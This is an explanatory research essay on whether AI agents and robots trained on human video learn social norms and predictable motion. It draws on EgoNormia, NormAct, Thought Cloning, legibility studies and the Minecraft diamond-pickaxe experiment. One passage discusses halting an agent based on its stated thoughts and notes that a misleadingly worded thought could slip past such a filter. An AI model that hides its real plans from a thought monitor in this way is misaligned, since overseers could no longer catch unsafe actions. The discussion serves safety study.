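Some norms are easy to see in video. In footage of a queue, newcomers go to the back and the person at the front reaches the counter next, so an agent trained to imitate people could learn to queue without anyone stating the rule. Personal distance should be even easier to learn, because it is visible in every frame and people step back when someone comes too close.

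Apologies are more informative because they mark what happened just before as a breach. A hand raised in apology after a bump distinguishes that bump from the many harmless touches on a crowded train. When the offender doesn't apologise, other people's reactions can also mark the breach. A stare or a shout is evidence of an injunctive norm even if the act that provoked it is common.

*VideoNorms* (2025) tests whether models can read such cues. The model receives a video segment, a transcript and a specific norm, and decides whether the behaviour follows or violates that norm. In a harder version, it must also cite evidence, such as gaze, gesture, distance or facial expression. But the question states the norm, so the model doesn't have to discover it.

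Behavioural cloning makes poor use of people's reactions because the policy predicts each action from what came before it, and the reactions come afterwards. Suppose people in the footage push into a queue on one visit in 200, somebody always objects, and the offender then apologises. The policy with the lowest loss also pushes in on one visit in 200 and then apologises. A model trained to predict the rest of the scene as well would have to learn that pushing in leads to angry faces, but developers would still need to make the agent avoid causing them.

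Reactions to violations also become rarer as people obey a norm more consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues made sure that at least one background agent broke the rule in every learning period, so that the newcomer had a violation to observe. Real footage may not include one, and it may almost never show people breaking the most serious prohibitions.

### EgoNormia

Several recent tests measure how well models judge conduct in video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday footage from wearable cameras. In one clip, a hiking companion's boot is stuck in mud, and the model has to choose what the camera wearer should do next. The options are to step into the mud to help, keep a polite distance and offer encouragement, stand on dry ground so the companion can hold on, or take another route, plus "none of the above". The approved answer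 is to help from dry ground, because a helper who steps into the mud may get stuck too. The model also has to pick the best justification and identify every socially sensible option.

The benchmark has 1,853 such questions from 1,077 videos. An AI model drafted the answers, including wrong ones that would suit a slightly different scene. The team removed questions that models could answer without seeing the clip, and two people checked each remaining question. A smaller verified set contains 200 questions on which five people agreed. The table shows how often each participant got both the action and the justification right.

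| Participant | All questions | Verified questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with video | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| o3-mini, with a written description | 41.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o, with video | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with neither | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| The same option every time | 25.3% | 25.3% |

The human score of 100% on the verified questions means little, because the team chose those questions for human agreement. The human score of 92.4% on the full set is more informative, and the best model fell far short of it.

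Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 questions to see why they made errors. More than 70% of the errors came from misjudging norms, and fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene. The most common error was misjudging which actions were socially sensible. Stronger models made a larger share of their errors by putting the wrong norm first when two conflicted, and for people the share was larger still. Models did fairly well on safety and coordination but poorly on communication and legibility (making one's intentions clear to others). An agent with that weakness could be hard to predict even if it otherwise behaved well.

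These scores do not show what models can learn from video alone, because all the models had also learned from text. o3-mini was given only another model's written descriptions of the clips, yet it did slightly better than GPT-4o, which was given the frames. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from reasoning about norms in words. The test also omits some of the information in video, since the clips had no sound and the models were given one frame per second. All the annotators lived in the United States, so a model could score low partly because it had learned a different culture's manners.

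To find out what video alone teaches, researchers could film actors reading someone else's diary, circling a chair and changing clothes, then show the clips to a model trained only on video that contains none of these acts. If the model found the diary clip no more surprising than the other two, it would have learned that the act is unusual but not that it is wrong. A difference in surprise would also be hard to interpret, because some acts look stranger than others.

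### Newer tests of judgement and action

Some of the gap between people and models may come from problems with EgoNormia's approved answers. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed with the approved actions, commonly because those actions took too little account of safety and coordination. In a lawn-mowing scene, one approved action dealt with clearing up later and ignored the immediate danger from the mower. When two people independently annotated 20 clips for the paper's new benchmark, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which to choose. People who share a norm can evidently still differ over what to do next, which limits how well anyone could predict them.

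Models can also mistake what someone else is doing for what they should do themselves. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took questions from EgoNormia and replaced one option with an action that somebody in the scene was already performing. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell by nearly half. On the team's own benchmark, where the right action depends on the viewer's role, GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, compared with 94.5% for a person. For example, in a baseball scene viewed from the umpire's position behind home plate, one model chose to hold the bat ready, as the batter was doing.

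When Jung and colleagues trained five open models further on an existing set of first-person material, all five did worse on the new benchmark, and Gemma 4 fell from 51.7% to 18.4%. They suspect that such footage lets a model rely on visible hands and feet instead of working out where it stands in the scene. The extra training taught the models to answer questions, so a cloned policy might not suffer in the same way. But many norms depend on a person's role, so an agent that copies the nearest person will break them.

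Knowing a norm is also different from acting on it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has models plan everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes, where they can reach the goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms or washing a dish after using it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of their combined trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A hint at the general kind of norm raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

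The models never washed the used dishes without a hint, although they reached the stated goal in 64.7% of those trials. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule, compliance rose to 42.7%. In another comparison, the team described the relevant objects and people to Gemini 3 Pro without mentioning any norm, and its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it general norms from a large database barely helped. The model had apparently learned many of the norms already but did not detect from the picture that one applied.

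### Adding words to the footage

Text can describe an act that nobody performs. If nobody in 10,000 video clips reads another person's diary or circles a chair, the clips don't distinguish the two acts, but a single sentence telling people not to read each other's diaries does. Text also contains blame, excuses and explanations. A footballer who picks up the ball may be cheating or may be the goalkeeper, and a reader can learn the difference from one line of a rulebook. Knowing the reason for a rule also helps people recognize exceptions. Someone who knows that a lawn is off limits to protect the grass will still cross it to reach a person who has collapsed there.

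People often talk while they film the videos they post online. Baker and colleagues trained a version of their Minecraft agent on captions by attaching the words spoken in each half-minute of video to every frame in it. They then tested the agent with seven sentences, running 1,000 five-minute games for each. The agent travelled farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water, and it collected more wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned those materials. But the team could not get it to hunt or gather flowers on request, and a sentence about making a house produced no convincing signs of building.

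All seven sentences describe what the player intends to do rather than what players ought to do. Captions that express disapproval could even backfire, because the agent learns what players do while certain words are being spoken. A player who says "I really shouldn't take this" is probably about to take it, so a well-trained agent given that sentence would become more likely to steal.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, propose using words in a different way. Their agent learns to produce a thought at each step and then to choose an action in light of it. Training minimises

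L = −Σₜ [α log π(thoughtₜ | mission, observations so far, earlier thoughts) + log π(aₜ | mission, observations so far, thoughtₜ)]

where the mission is the instruction the agent receives. The second term is ordinary behavioural cloning with the thought as an extra input. The first makes the agent predict what the demonstrator was thinking, and α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, determines how much that counts.

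Recorded speech could in principle reveal norms that people follow by not doing something. If a worker sees a diary and says "that's private, I'll leave it", the recording shows that the worker chose not to read it, and the agent has to learn when to expect that thought. However, people probably voice a prohibition mostly when they are tempted or are teaching someone, so the norms they take most for granted would still go unspoken.

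Hu and Clune have not tested this, because their experiments used no human thoughts. They worked in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms where an agent follows instructions to do things like fetch a ball or open a door. A hand-written program solved a million mazes, and the researchers translated its internal plans into sentences like "open red door to explore". They added random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real data.

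The agent trained on thoughts learned faster than an ordinary clone and performed better in the end. It also beat a version with almost the same network but no thoughts to imitate, so its larger size does not explain the result. Its advantage grew on mazes harder than those in training. When the researchers supplied the program's own thoughts, the agent solved nearly all of the hardest mazes, which suggests its remaining weakness was in planning.

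Hu and Clune claim three safety benefits: developers can see why the agent goes wrong, steer it by changing its thoughts, and stop it before it carries out a dangerous plan. To test the third, they declared certain acts unsafe after training, such as touching anything red, and halted the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it planned one. This prevented almost all of the unsafe acts, and it worked even when the agent had been told to fetch an object it was forbidden to pick up. Apart from movement, nearly everything the agent did appeared in its thoughts beforehand, including in unfamiliar mazes.

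### When people's words mislead

The thoughts in that experiment were accurate because they came from the program that chose the actions, whereas a person's commentary has no such link to their real reasons. Hu and Clune acknowledge that an agent trained on human thoughts could pick up "false yet persuasive rationalizations", but argue that developers could see such flaws and stop them from turning into actions. This works only if the thought describes the act accurately. Someone who takes a colleague's lunch may well think of it as borrowing, and if an agent had the same thought, a filter that looks for theft would let it pass.

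Stated norms can also differ from what people do. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would presumably tell a learner to stop fully, so an agent that learned only from such advice would not drive the way they do.

Researchers could measure how far behavior diverges from stated norms by pausing first-person footage just before a choice, asking viewers what the camera wearer should do, and comparing their answers with what the wearer did. If nine in ten viewers say the wearer should wash the cup, but half of wearers leave it in the sink, an agent trained to imitate the wearers will leave it there about half the time. Developers would then have to decide whether they want an agent that does what the wearers do or what the viewers say they should do.

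## Robots trained on human motion, and whether onlookers can tell what they will do

Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot needs to anticipate both whether it will wash the cups and how its arm will move. Roboticists have had a formal account of this kind of anticipation since 2013, and it helps show what a robot could gain by copying people.

### Two cups and one hand

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, meaning P(path | goal) is high. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal early, meaning P(goal | path so far) quickly becomes high for the true goal. Predictability in this sense is narrower than the ability to forecast what an agent will do, because it assumes the observer already knows the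 agent's goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable and legible motion to two styles of handwriting. Predictable motion is like the usual scrawl people use in a diary, which anyone who knows them would expect, and legible motion is like the more careful writing they use when somebody else has to read it.

Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, then

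P(path | goal) ∝ e^(−C(path))

and Bayes' rule turns this into an inference about the goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart on a table, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm back from the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The direct path is 40.3 cm long, and a curve that first swings out to the right is 42.6 cm. If each extra centimetre makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, an observer who knows the goal would consider the curve about a tenth as likely as the direct path.

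An observer who doesn't know the goal can compare how far the hand still has to travel to each cup. The table shows how likely this observer thinks it is that the cup on the right is the goal, if they start from even odds and expect the hand to finish by the shortest route.

| How far forward the hand has moved | Direct path | Curve to the right |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 60% | 87% |
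| Halfway | 77% | 98% |
| Three quarters of the way | 96% | 99.7% |

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual legibility score, which averages this probability over the movement and weights early moments more heavily. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three moments in the table, the direct path scores 0.72 and the curve 0.93.

Copying ordinary human reaching should therefore make a robot more predictable, but not necessarily legible. People mostly reach straight for things, and a camera worn by someone tidying a kitchen alone records movements that nobody else had to interpret. A robot trained to copy these movements would learn to reach directly, even when that leaves its target ambiguous. People may exaggerate their movements more when they work together, so training on footage of teamwork might make a robot somewhat more legible.

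The case for human video also has a weakness under this model. If the most predictable path is the shortest one, a robot trained on reward could learn it from a penalty on path length, without any human data. Human recordings would help more where a robot's most efficient movement would surprise people, for example if its wrist can turn all the way round.

### What people expected to see

Dragan and her co-authors tested the definitions on 432 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reach for one of two objects along a direct or an exaggerated path. Some knew the goal and rated how well the movement matched their expectations, from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for an early correct guess.

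As the model predicted, the direct path matched expectations better than the exaggerated one, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated path was more legible, with a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct path. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each measure.

HERB was an exception. Participants found its exaggerated path at least as expected as its direct one, so the researchers asked five more people how they thought it would reach. Each imagined a different motion. One thought HERB would come in from the side because its big hand would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected it to be more careful than a human, and a third thought it was too stiff to reach straight and would move one joint at a time. The fourth imagined it grasping the bottle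 from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the second object for support.

A robot that copied human reaching perfectly would probably have surprised several of these people. Observers can predict humanlike motion in a robot only if they expect that robot to move like a person, and their expectations seem to depend on what they think its body can do.

In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa exaggerated the dot's motion by letting it stray further and further from the direct path. Legibility rose at first, then stopped improving. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

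The exaggerated path helped less when a person was reaching, because participants took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small oddity lowers their confidence. If the same applies to humanlike robots, the more a robot moves like a person, the less it can exaggerate before it confuses people.

Engineers who want a robot's motion to be legible usually design it that way. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that infers a user's goal and helps them steer towards it. The robot chooses movements partly to distinguish that goal from the alternatives, so it may start by veering slightly off the direct path. This reduced users' effort by 27% in a physical experiment, apparently because they could tell when the robot had inferred the right goal and let it take over sooner. Dragan (2015), in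 *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also found that planning for predictability and legibility improved performance on a joint physical task and people's trust or comfort.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

Training robots on human video poses the same missing-action problem as training the Minecraft agent, but hand tracking replaces the inverse dynamics model. Software estimates the positions of the wrist and fingers in each frame, and a second step, called retargeting, converts those positions into angles for the robot's joints.

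In *VideoDex* (2022), Shaw, Bahl and Pathak pretrained a robot on clips of people in kitchens, using between 500 and 3,000 clips for each type of task. They then trained it on 120 to 175 remote-controlled demonstrations per task. The robot picked up unfamiliar objects 77% of the time, compared with 38% for a similar policy trained without the human clips.

Newer systems use far more footage. For *EgoScale*, a project led from NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. They tracked 21 points on each hand and fitted them to a robot hand with 22 joints, within the joints' limits. They then trained the network on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of remote-controlled robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. Finally, they trained it on a small set of robot demonstrations for each test task, usually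 100.

The tests included sorting cards, unscrewing a bottle and moving liquid with a syringe. In a comparison that left out the middle stage, the average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The networks that best predicted people's hand movements in new video also controlled the robot best. In Minecraft, by contrast, agents that predicted players more accurately did not reliably play better. Success at these tasks does not show that the robot moved like a person, although Zheng and colleagues noticed smoother behaviour after human pretraining.

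Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as another kind of robot. They started from π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on many robots, and continued training it on equal parts human and robot data. They used only three to five hours of human data per task.

In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, while the human videos showed people sorting them by colour. Adding the human videos to the training data raised the share of eggs the robot put in the right carton from 57% to 78%. It also raised the robot's success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%. Human video gave no benefit when the model had seen little or no robot data beforehand.

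The egg experiment shows that a robot can pick up a human convention from video. Someone who had watched the people sort eggs could predict which carton the robot would choose, even if its arm moved nothing like theirs. But the convention came from a few hours of footage recorded for that purpose, so the result is weak evidence about habits that nobody set out to teach. In a table-clearing task, human video helped in much the same way as data from a different model of robot arm. The model may have learned from people mainly what it could have learned from any robot doing the same job.

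### Where the resemblance goes

Some of the resemblance to everyday human behavior disappears before training starts. Kareer and colleagues told the people they filmed to repeat each task, as robot operators do, and to keep their hands in view of the camera, which people don't do when they tidy their own kitchens.

Converting human motion to fit a robot's body loses further information. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Human2Robot* that a person's hand may cross the whole screen while the robot arm gets only halfway. They corrected this by giving the hand and arm a shared coordinate system, and the VideoDex team rescaled and rotated human paths to fit the robot's workspace. These corrections preserve the shape of a movement but change its size or direction, which matters to someone standing next to the arm.

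Human finger movements are harder to transfer to a robot than reaching movements. Xie and colleagues left out tasks such as screwing because their gripper could not do them. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to tell from video how far a hand had opened around an object, so their robot learned when to close its gripper from robot data alone. Human video may therefore have influenced how the robot reaches for a cup, but it did not teach the robot how to grip it.

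Giving a robot a humanlike hand may not make it move more like a person. *ImMimic* (2025) hypothesized that robot hands resembling human ones would stay closer to the human demonstrations, but found that they did not. Human data can evidently help a robot whose body cannot reproduce human movement. Zheng and colleagues found that human pretraining improved the performance of a robot with shorter arms and three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points, though the network also needed some practice data from that robot.

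Some methods deliberately discard the person's movement. In *SafeMimic* (2025), the robot extracts from a video the sequence of changes the person made, then tries grasps and motions until it finds ones that work for its own body. It stores the successful ones and favours them the next time. If a person opens a cupboard by hooking two fingers under the handle, the robot might clamp the handle from the side. The door would open the same way, but an onlooker who expected the robot to move its arm as the person did would be wrong.

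Averaging can also remove variety. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, recorded 22 people tracing letters on a touchscreen to steer a simulated arm. Individual tracings took from 0.3 to 14.7 seconds. The learned model produced one path for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, lasting between 1.0 and 4.4 seconds. This loss of variation makes the robot easier to predict than the people who demonstrated the letters. Someone who has watched it write a B once knows exactly how it will write the next one.

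### Whether the motion looks human

Kenan and colleagues then asked 21 other people to rate the robot's writing on a scale from the original font (0) to human writing (100). The mean rating was 71.5, and 81% of ratings were above the midpoint. However, participants judged the finished letter along with the movement, and said speed influenced them least. The study also did not compare the robot with an arm following a programmed path, so some of the score may come from the shape of the letters or from the way any simulated arm draws.

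In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed differences in appearance by converting 1,000 five-second clips of people and humanoid robots to show the same plain computer-generated body. Thirty people rated how humanlike the movement in each clip was, from 0 to 5. After the researchers excluded five inconsistent raters, real robots scored well below people.

| Action | People | Real humanoid robots |
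|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 |
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 |

The true gap could be larger, because the conversion software was built for human bodies and may have smoothed away some oddities in the robots' movement. The robots came from 28 teams using various methods, so their scores do not measure the effect of human training data. A second group of clips, which showed simulated robots replaying motion captured from people, is more relevant. These clips scored higher than those of the real robots. Some of the human resemblance is probably lost when a physical robot has to keep its balance, although the two groups did not perform quite the same actions.

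Even in simulation, copying a person's movements closely does not guarantee that a robot will look human. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people watched a simulated humanoid gesture along with speech. They rated gestures retargeted directly from a person 2.67 out of 5 for human-likeness, and gestures that the ECHO-G system generated from the speech and its text 3.45. The generated gestures also seemed to fit the rhythm of the speech better. Perhaps a movement that looks natural on a human body looks awkward on one with different proportions, or perhaps the retargeting was poor.

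Robots can now look more human than they move. According to *I-Robot*, ordinary clothes are often enough to make a commercial humanoid visually indistinguishable from a person. The paper therefore uses movement to tell them apart, which could help if, for example, someone used security footage of a robot as a false alibi. Onlookers who mistake such a robot for a person will presumably expect it to do what a person would, such as catch a falling glass or step aside on the stairs.

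There seems to be little direct evidence that a humanlike look makes people overestimate a robot. The closest comes from the five people who imagined HERB's reach. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that beliefs about the robot's abilities had shaped what these people expected. But HERB's looks mostly led them to expect clumsiness or caution, and five people are too few to settle the question.

### Forecasts that nobody has compared

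Like the judges who rated game agents, the participants in these rating studies assessed motion they had already seen. In the study for *ViT-H* (2026), for example, 20 people with a background in computer vision or robotics chose which of two humanoid movements better matched a human video. Kenan and colleagues asked about predictability, and the average answer was 3.52 out of 5, but the question concerned attitudes to humanlike robots, and nobody had to predict what the arm would do next.

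No published study appears to compare how well people predict the behaviour of robots trained on human video and robots trained on reward. The closest work covers only parts of this question. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned how two simulated robots behave and then predicted their actions in new settings. One robot was a taxi that delivered packages and was rewarded for passing recharge stations and penalised for driving through mud. Rewards defined both robots' behaviour, so the study did not include a robot trained on human video for comparison.

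*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a robot trained by imitation to put soup cans on a shelf. It usually succeeded, but sometimes it hovered over a can without grasping it, pushed its gripper into the can or shoved the can into the shelf. The researchers asked people what information would help them decide whether to use such a robot, but did not ask them to predict what it would do next. The failures still matter for prediction because a person who missed a can would try again, and an onlooker would expect the robot to do the same.

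Researchers could also use the forecasting test suggested earlier for Minecraft agents in the two-cup scene, comparing an arm trained on human video with one trained on a reward that penalizes long paths. Early in each reach, observers would predict which cup the hand was heading for and where it would be a second later. Telling only some observers the goal would separate predictability from legibility. Including failed attempts would show whether people can tell when an arm that moves like a person is about to do something no person would do.

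Practice might not remove a difference between the two arms. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which familiarity helped people anticipate a robot, but the benefit was severely limited, especially when the robot moved less naturally. If that holds for learned policies, people may never learn to anticipate some reward-trained robots as well as robots that move in familiar ways.

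## Reward training on top of human video: the diamond pickaxe experiment

In OpenAI's Minecraft project, Baker and colleagues cloned a policy from human video, then trained it by reward to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. They also repeated the training from random weights and without the KL penalty.

To make a diamond pickaxe, a player has to chop wood, make wooden and then stone tools, smelt iron in a furnace, and dig down to where the diamonds are, where there are also lava and monsters. Contractors who set out to make one succeeded in fewer than half of their 20-minute attempts.

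### What the agent earned points for

The agent earned points for every item on the way to the pickaxe, and later items were worth more.

| Stage | Items that earned points | Most the agent could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | Up to 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks and 11 cobblestones, plus one crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 8 |
| Coal | Up to 5 pieces of coal and 16 torches | 4 |
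| Iron | Up to 3 pieces of ore, 3 ingots and one iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | Any number of diamonds (2.67 each) and diamond pickaxes (8 each) | No limit |

The team based these quantities on what they thought a person would gather, but the agent played somewhat differently. It rarely collected the spare logs or placed the torches, and it rarely smelted with coal. Instead, it learned to burn wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools, which Baker and colleagues call an advanced technique. Without data on how often human players do this, it is unclear whether the agent learned it from video or found it by trial and error.

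The reward did not depend on how the agent got the items, but training favoured speed, because each reward counted 0.1% less for every step the agent had to wait for it. The agent took 20 steps a second, so a ten-second stop to pick flowers made every later reward count about 18% less. Training of this kind tends to remove habits that serve no purpose in the game, and those habits would be the best evidence of inheritance.

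To save computing power, the team used a model with 248 million weights, about half the size of their largest. It played roughly 1.3 million ten-minute games in six days. That is about 25 years of play, three times as long as all the video used for pretraining.

### A penalty that fades

The team expected the agent to forget skills before it had a chance to use them. The model had seen people smelt iron, for example, but it could not earn anything for smelting until it had learned to gather ore and build a furnace. By then, training on the earlier steps might have erased what it knew. To prevent this, the team added a KL penalty towards a frozen copy of the pretrained policy:

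penalty = ρ × Σ pretrained(a) × ln[pretrained(a) / new(a)]

Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty, which replaced the bonus for random behaviour that developers often use to make an agent explore. An agent that had not learned which action was best would therefore tend to do what players do instead of pressing random keys.

When ρ was too high, the agent could not learn to earn the reward properly, and when it was too low, the agent forgot its skills. The team therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.03. They lowered it so that the agent could eventually maximise the reward, however far its behaviour had to move from the pretrained policy's.

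The formula puts the pretrained policy first, but the divergence in the earlier fence example put the new policy first. The order affects which changes are penalized most heavily. Suppose players at a fence walk around it 90% of the time, break through it 10% of the time, and tunnel under it one time in a million.

| Change in the new policy | Penalty with the pretrained policy first (ρ = 1) | Penalty with the new policy first (ρ = 1) |
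|---|---|---|
| It breaks the fence only 0.1% of the time and otherwise walks round | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| It tunnels half the time and otherwise acts as before | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The version used for the Minecraft agent is relatively strict about giving up things people sometimes do and lenient about taking up things they almost never do. This helps preserve rarely used skills such as smelting, but it does less to keep an agent from adopting strange new habits.

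### Four training runs

| Starting point | KL penalty | Reward per game | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Video-trained model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same model after extra cloning on early-game video | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxes in 2.5% of games |
| The same model after extra cloning on early-game video | No | 4 at most | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

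The agent that started from a random network got its few sticks by breaking leaves, which is easy but inefficient. The video-trained model learned to mine iron ore but never to smelt it, probably because it tried smelting so rarely that it almost never got the reward. Extra cloning on the first minutes of new games solved this. In preliminary tests, the team also started from a model trained on house-building play. That agent learned faster at first, but the one that started from the early-game model overtook it after about 800,000 games.

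Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games. The agent could make only the four items it could already make before reward training. Baker and colleagues think it forgot the later skills while it practised the earlier ones.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison also changed the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. At the usual rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The team tried five rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the usual one. They suspect that the penalty also keeps single updates from changing the policy too much, so some of the difference may come from more stable training rather than from remembered skills. The team also ran each version only once.

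### The agent's results beside people's

The team compared their best agent with contractors asked to make a diamond pickaxe. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

| Result within ten minutes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Made an iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Collected diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Made a diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |
| Of those with an iron pickaxe, collected diamonds | About 25% | 26% |
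| Of those with diamonds, made a diamond pickaxe | About 13% | 80% |

The agent did better than the human contractors at making an iron pickaxe and slightly better at collecting diamonds. However, the contractors had 20 minutes, so they had less reason to hurry during the first ten.

The last row matters for predictability. When a person finds diamonds, an observer can be fairly confident that they will go on to make a diamond pickaxe, but the same prediction about the agent would usually be wrong. The agent closely resembled people for most of the task, then differed at the end. It may have found its diamonds too late, or found fewer than the three it needed. It had also seen few examples of the final step, because the early-game footage covered only the first five minutes of each video.

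Baker and colleagues did not measure how humanlike the finished agent's play was. They describe it exploring caves, mining in efficient patterns and returning to crafting tables it had placed earlier. Good players do all of these things, but an agent could also learn them because they save time. The experiment shows that a human prior made a very hard task learnable, and that the penalty probably helped to preserve skills. The team did not intend the penalty to preserve humanlike habits and did not test whether it did.

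### Why fine-tuned agents forget

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the run without the penalty as evidence that forgetting can make training collapse, although Baker and colleagues reported only that the run stalled.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain more clearly how forgetting happens. For example, a robot may already know how to pick up a cylinder, but now have to open a drawer first. While it practises opening the drawer, it never gets as far as the cylinder. Learning to open the drawer also changes weights it needs for picking things up, and nothing in its practice corrects those changes, so by the time it can open the drawer, it has forgotten the rest of the task.

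The same pattern appeared in NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon. The model had learned by imitating a bot rather than people, and it scored about 5,000 points before reward training. Ordinary reward training made it worse, but reward training with a KL penalty like the one in the Minecraft experiment raised its score to over 10,000.

This kind of penalty applies only in situations the agent reaches during training, which is an important weakness. The NetHack dungeon contains a box-pushing puzzle that the agent did not reach early on, and the penalty preserved its skill there poorly. Rehearsing saved examples of the puzzle worked better. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in models that reason about images and text. Developers usually compute the penalty on data from the current task, but the forgetting comes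 from changes in how the model handles earlier tasks.

The gap probably matters even more for dispositions than for skills. An agent hunting for diamonds has little reason to visit a village, so if training changed how it behaves there, the change would barely affect the penalty or its score.

An agent can also relearn a forgotten skill in a different way. In one of Wołczyk and colleagues' robot tasks, the agent forgot how to push an object round a wall, then relearned it. But it still gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before, so it had apparently found another method. A clone could similarly lose a human way of doing something and regain the same success rate with a method no person would use.

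Newer results are more encouraging for large models. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reward to train robot models on one task after another, with no special method to prevent forgetting. The models had already learned to act by imitation and could follow written instructions. In the main experiments, success on earlier tasks fell by no more than about one percentage point on average.

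This depended on a large pretrained model, reward training on the robot's own attempts, and LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Tasks the model had not practised were the best test of what it retained.

| Training method | Success on unpractised tasks afterwards |
|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 57% |
| Cloning instead of reward training | 1% |
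| A much smaller network | 0% |
| No LoRA | 0% |

Before this training, each model succeeded at roughly half of these tasks. The Minecraft agent had 248 million weights, compared with 7 billion in the main robot model, so it was probably more prone to forgetting.

Reward training can change a policy less than cloning does because it reinforces actions the policy already takes. Unlike cloning, it cannot suddenly make an action common if the policy almost never takes it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models forget more the further they move from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task, and that reward training reaches the same performance with less movement. This should help preserve a human prior at first, but many small changes can still add up to a large one.

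*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty preserved most of a model's initial ability to solve coding problems but sharply limited its improvement. On maths problems, the stronger penalty also limited improvement, and the model still forgot more of what it had learned than one that rehearsed its own successful solutions.

### Limiting an agent to human movements

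These studies measure whether an agent can still do a task, not whether it does the task as a person would. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* tests human-likeness directly. Its method, macro action quantization (MAQ), restricts the agent to a small set of human movements instead of penalising it for moving away from human behaviour.

The researchers used a simulated robot hand with four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen and moving a ball. For each task they had 25 recordings of people controlling the hand remotely, and they used 22 of them for training. The recordings include the exact actions, so the experiment is evidence about human demonstrations in general rather than about video.

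They first cut the recordings into overlapping fragments, usually nine actions long. An encoder network turns each fragment m, together with the hand's situation, into a list of numbers e. The method replaces e with the closest entry eₖ in a codebook, which typically has 16 entries. A decoder network then uses that entry and the situation to rebuild the fragment as m̃. Training minimises

L = ‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg[e] − eₖ‖² + β‖e − sg[eₖ]‖²

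where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the rebuilt fragment match the human one. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the output towards the entry.

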